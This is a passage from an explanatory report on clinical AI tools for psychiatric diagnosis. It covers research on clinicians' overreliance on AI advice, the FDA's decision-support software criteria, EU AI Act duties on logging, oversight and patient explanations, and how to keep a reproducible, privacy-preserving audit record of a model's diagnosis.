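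The mere presence of an explanation seems to be a less important cause. In the antidepressant experiment, accuracy with wrong recommendations was 0.311 when they came with a placebo explanation and 0.298 when they came with no explanation. If having any explanation were enough to persuade people, accuracy should have been lower with the placebo.

### Remedies compared

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

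The simplest way to make a clinician consider the evidence is to ask for her judgement before showing her the model's. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used this order for 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 79% of the time, and 96% of those switches gave the correct diagnosis. In 33 cases, they rejected its answer and their final diagnosis was correct.

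Only 13 of the 46 correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned began with a disagreement with the AI. In the other 33, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer, so its advice doesn't readily explain the change. These are good results, but the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so they may not be due to the order. The AI was also usually right when clinicians switched, so switching was sensible. An initial diagnosis at least leaves a record of what the clinician thought before the AI influenced her.

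Questions may work better than explanations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser and measured whether people followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions from the AI significantly improved how well people made this distinction, while visual explanations made no significant difference. Showing the system's past performance apparently led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong. For the invented patient, the AI could usefully ask, "Has she ever needed much less sleep without feeling tired?" The psychiatrist would have to ask the patient to find out, but could agree with a paragraph about early waking without doing anything.

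The case for showing clinicians contrary evidence rests more on reasoning than on results so far. The ranked list in radiology did badly, but it gave reasons for each diagnosis, not against it. PrISM shows features that count against its choice, and the psychologists found them natural to read, but the study did not measure how accurate the psychologists were. Evaluative AI, which returns evidence on request, gave no clear benefit in the experiment with members of the public.

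Only the small autism study has tested source links with clinicians. A link shows a trainee what the record contains, but not how to interpret it.

Highlighting part of a scan has also added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not significant.

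Adding a plain warning takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with an AI's help. Some were told that the AI was 20% wrong, some were told, equivalently, that it was 80% correct, and the rest were told nothing. When the AI gave bad advice, their error rates were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. The warning didn't appear to make people worse at using correct advice. However, a psychiatrist might stop noticing such a warning after seeing it on 500 reports.

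### The time that checking takes

Few of these experiments reproduce the pressure of a clinic. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model spent 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the rest, and scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74%. Neither difference was significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained little from advice that was usually good.

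That trial found no evidence that language models slow doctors down, but the doctors didn't have to audit anything. A 45-minute interview at 150 words a minute produces a 6,750-word transcript, which takes 27 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Following five evidence links at 20 seconds each takes less than two minutes, but the links cover only what the report cites, so a clinician would have to read the full transcript to find statement 7.

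One of the Danish psychologists said that screening "needs to go fast", and another would probably look only at the probability plot and click further if the result wasn't clear-cut. This is a reasonable way to save time if the model is uncertain whenever it is likely to be wrong. It fails when the model predicts depression with high confidence from a patient's questionnaire answers but never received the text that describes the patient's manic episode.

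Checking also catches fewer errors per hour as a tool improves. Suppose clinicians spend five minutes on each of 100 reports, ten of which are wrong, and catch three of the ten. They spend 500 minutes, or about 167 minutes for each error caught. If the tool improves until only two reports in 100 are wrong, and clinicians still catch 30% of errors, each error caught takes about 833 minutes. A busy clinic will be tempted to stop checking well before that, and then nobody will be looking for the errors that still affect two patients in every 100.

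A clinic can limit the time spent on checks by choosing short ones that don't rely on the software to detect a problem, such as asking every patient the tool labels as depressed about past periods of high energy and little sleep.

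## What records and explanations do regulators require?

US law gives developers a reason to let clinicians check a tool's output. Software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations and it meets certain other conditions. Otherwise it is a device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require clearance or approval before the developer sells it.

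### The four criteria in US law

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
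2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The type of input can make software a device regardless of how well it explains its output. For example, the FDA counts a program as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of someone coughing or reciting sentences. Software that infers depression from a patient's tone of voice would probably be a device for the same reason, while software that analyzes a transcript of the patient's speech might not be. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device whatever its input.

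### What the clinician should see

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- **Purpose:** the intended use, users and patients.
- **Inputs:** the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Method:** a plain-language summary of the approach, such as statistical modelling or the judgement of an expert panel.
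- **Validation:** the data behind the method and the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely.
- **This patient:** the relevant facts about her, and any values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her data to the criteria in a practice guideline. A rule-based record that marks each DSM-5 condition "yes", "no" or "not established" does almost exactly this. To avoid overloading the reader, the agency recommends starting with the information that matters most for the decision and making further detail available. For the invented patient, that would put statement 7 on the first screen. Some developers may have to run usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

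Under the FDA's guidance, whether software is a device can depend on what it displays. Two of the guidance's example programs search a database of clinical studies and return a ranked list of treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program is not a device, because it gives the clinician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and includes warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device. It is the only clearly psychiatric case among the guidance's 32 examples of software that remains a device.

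None of these recommendations includes explaining the model's internals. The FDA comes closest in an example about mammograms, where the software fails partly because clinicians have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". That information concerns which parts of the input affected the output. A developer might provide it as SHAP scores or a written rationale, and the guidance sets no test of whether either is faithful.

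Developers who use language models may find it harder to follow the recommendation to describe the data. A company that builds a psychiatric tool on another company's model may not know what text the model was trained on. It can still describe the patients on whom it validated the tool, which is probably more useful to a clinician.

### Urgent decisions and single diagnoses

Software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for stroke or sepsis, fails the fourth criterion and is therefore a device. Even if it explains its output well, the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

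Software that returns one specific diagnosis usually fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards such an output as directing the clinician's judgement. A list of possible diagnoses, ranked or not, can pass. The FDA makes an exception for a single diagnosis where only one option is clinically appropriate. In its example, a program that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", provided that a professional reviews and finalises the result.

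The guidance gives little justification for this exception. Presumably, a developer who had to list alternatives in every case would add implausible ones that help nobody. The exception is also weaker than a legal exemption, because the FDA states only that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

### Applying the guidance to two psychiatric tools

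The guidance has no example of software that diagnoses depression from an interview or predicts suicide, so the following is inference.

A tool that gave the invented patient only the label "major depressive disorder" would not fit the exception, because bipolar disorder is not highly improbable. In the earlier worked example, the probability of bipolar disorder was 0.15 before statement 7 and 0.80 afterwards. The FDA gives no figure for "highly improbable", but neither probability seems low enough to qualify.

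The exception also depends on the software finding the relevant evidence. If a tool missed statement 7, it might rate bipolar disorder as highly improbable and present depression alone. That error, which an audit should catch, would make the output appear to meet the FDA's condition. A report that ranked both diagnoses, showed "symptom count met, four conditions open" and listed the missing thyroid test would have a much better claim to the exemption.

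The suicide-risk model that Chen and colleagues describe is harder to classify. Its inputs need not include images or signals, and it predicts attempts within a month of an emergency visit. The FDA extends the exception to software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A month is much longer, but the guidance also excludes software for urgent decisions, and an emergency doctor would use the score to decide whether the patient can go home that night. The score would therefore probably be a device in an emergency department. A similar score used at a planned outpatient appointment would have a stronger case for the exception.

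If the score is a device, the FDA's device requirements apply to it, so the clinician's own review is not the only safeguard. Device status doesn't make the score unsafe or illegal.

### What the FDA has done about generative AI in mental health

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health medical devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including some that increase patients' access to professionals. A language model sold for diagnosing depression would fit this definition.

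The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. According to the FDA's page about the committee, it discussed benefits, risks and ways to reduce them, including the evidence a developer should have before selling a device and the monitoring that should follow. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members worried about people's susceptibility to AI output, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts and the effects of long-term use.

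As of December 2025, the FDA had not yet approved any generative AI tool for mental health, according to *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), an article by the law firm Venable. After the meeting, another law firm, Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, made the broader claim that none of the more than 1,200 AI-based devices authorised by the FDA was for mental health. These are lawyers' summaries, not official counts, and they don't cover 2026. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has reviewed a language model just because a vendor sells it for psychiatric use.

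### Logging, transparency and oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. Most of the duties that matter for an audit apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must make the system traceable enough for people to identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. A provider of psychiatric software therefore has to work out what an adequate log contains.

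The European Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups and specify the input data. If the system has features that help to explain its output, the instructions should describe them. A hospital could therefore expect to learn how well a tool performs on patients with a history of mania, if the provider considers that group relevant, but not how the model computed one patient's label.

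The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight that covers much of what the experiments with clinicians tested. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks. It may be unclear whether "support" includes time to read the transcript, which matters for the Danish psychologists who said that screening has to be fast.

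### A patient's right to an explanation

These three duties mainly help the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

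This right covers only decisions based on systems in most of Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Medical devices can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists products that other EU laws already regulate. If a diagnostic tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device, Article 86 doesn't apply, so the invented patient would probably have no right under it to an explanation of her label. She might still have one under data protection law. An opinion article from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already provide a right to an explanation.

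But an emergency suicide-risk score may fall under Annex III, which includes triage systems for emergency healthcare patients, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a hospital used the score to decide whom to see first, a patient who waited for hours as a result might be able to ask for an explanation. Annex III also covers emotion recognition, which could include some tools that infer mood from a patient's face or voice.

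### Which deadline applies to medical software?

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, places medical devices under Annex I, so the duties on logging, transparency and oversight start on 2 August 2028 for a diagnostic tool that is a high-risk medical device.

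Emergency triage software can fall into both groups. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that triage tools that count as medical devices must comply with both device law and the AI Act. The date that would apply to them is less clear, so a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems under Annex III do not apply until December 2027, so it seems doubtful that a patient could use the right before then.

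A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can also limit duties under the AI Act where device law already provides equivalent protection. A hospital that wants a usable audit record of a diagnosis in 2026 will have to ask for one in its contract.

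### An audit record for one diagnosis

A log that meets an engineer's needs can still be of little use to a clinician. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures come from how people and the system work together. For example, it may be unclear who is responsible for checking the output. Guidance from the aai-institute on the Act's record-keeping duty recommends logging users' changes as well as the model's inputs and outputs.

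For the invented patient, a record that a clinician could use later might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Transcript, version 2, with all eight numbered statements |
| Model version | Exact name and release date of the model, with its settings |
| Instructions | Full text of the request, including the DSM-5 criteria supplied to the model |
| Output | "Major depressive disorder", with evidence links to statements 1 to 5 |
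| Alternatives shown | None |
| Clinician's changes | Replaced the label with "depressive episode, past mania not excluded", citing statement 7 |
| Time | Output at 10:02, opened by Dr A at 10:15, changed at 10:24 |

The record should include the instructions given to the model, because an added line such as "The referring doctor suspects depression" could have changed the label. It should also keep the model's original output beside the clinician's version. Otherwise, the hospital would see only the corrected diagnosis and might conclude that the tool had been right.

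The entry for alternatives helps explain an error. Suppose the clinician had accepted the label and the patient later turned out to have bipolar disorder. If the screen had listed bipolar disorder, the hospital would want to know why the clinician dismissed it, but if the screen had shown only depression, the display would have contributed to the error. A log of the model's output alone may not distinguish these cases, because the software may generate a list of alternatives and hide it behind a button.

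Review times are useful mainly when looked at across many reports. If clinicians accepted 300 reports in a row and spent less than ten seconds on most of them, they were probably not checking the evidence. A single quick acceptance is weak evidence of this, since the clinician may have just interviewed the patient herself.

### Why running the model again is not enough

If a question arises about a language model's output, running the model again on the saved input may give a different answer. Rerunning works for a logistic regression, which gives the same probability whenever the weights and the input are the same.

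One reason is that language models often choose each fragment of text partly at random, according to its probability. Suppose a model labels the invented patient "major depressive disorder" in 70% of runs and "bipolar disorder" in the other 30%. The chance that two runs agree is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Developers can often turn off the random choice, so that the model always takes the most likely fragment, but even then the output may vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. In a large model, the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the computer is handling. When two fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny difference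 can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

The system may also have changed since the diagnosis. A vendor can update a model without changing its name, withdraw an old version, or revise instructions that the hospital never sees. If the tool looks up passages in a diagnostic manual, it may now retrieve them from a newer edition.

A second run can't establish what the clinician saw the first time, so the record has to contain the original output. Repeated runs are still useful for testing how stable the label is. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the exact version, which makes the output much easier to reproduce closely than with a rented model.

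### Keeping the record without exposing the patient

A complete audit record is also a detailed account of someone's private life. The invented patient's eight statements reveal a death in the family, what she did with her savings and a possible manic episode. Removing her name might not hide her identity, since a colleague could recognise a woman whose father died seven weeks ago and who spent her savings last spring. Real interviews often contain details about relatives too. Every extra copy of the record, including any that the vendor keeps, adds to the risk of a leak.

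Under Article 26, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission text allows exceptions under other laws, especially those on personal data. It also requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Six months may be too short for a clinical audit. If a patient started an antidepressant and became manic nine months later, the log from the time of the prescription might be gone. Keeping every interview for ten years would avoid that problem but leave far more material to protect.

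A clinic can reduce the conflict by storing the transcript once, in the medical record, and putting only its version number and a digital fingerprint in the log. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and any edit almost certainly changes it. A reviewer can use it to confirm that the transcript is the one the model received, but not to recover a deleted transcript. The output still needs protection because it quotes the patient, and the clinic should decide who may open the log and for what purpose, as the aai-institute recommends.

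If the clinic kept only the passages that the output cites, it would lose the evidence of any omission. For the invented patient, it would delete statement 7, and a later reviewer could not tell that the output had omitted it.
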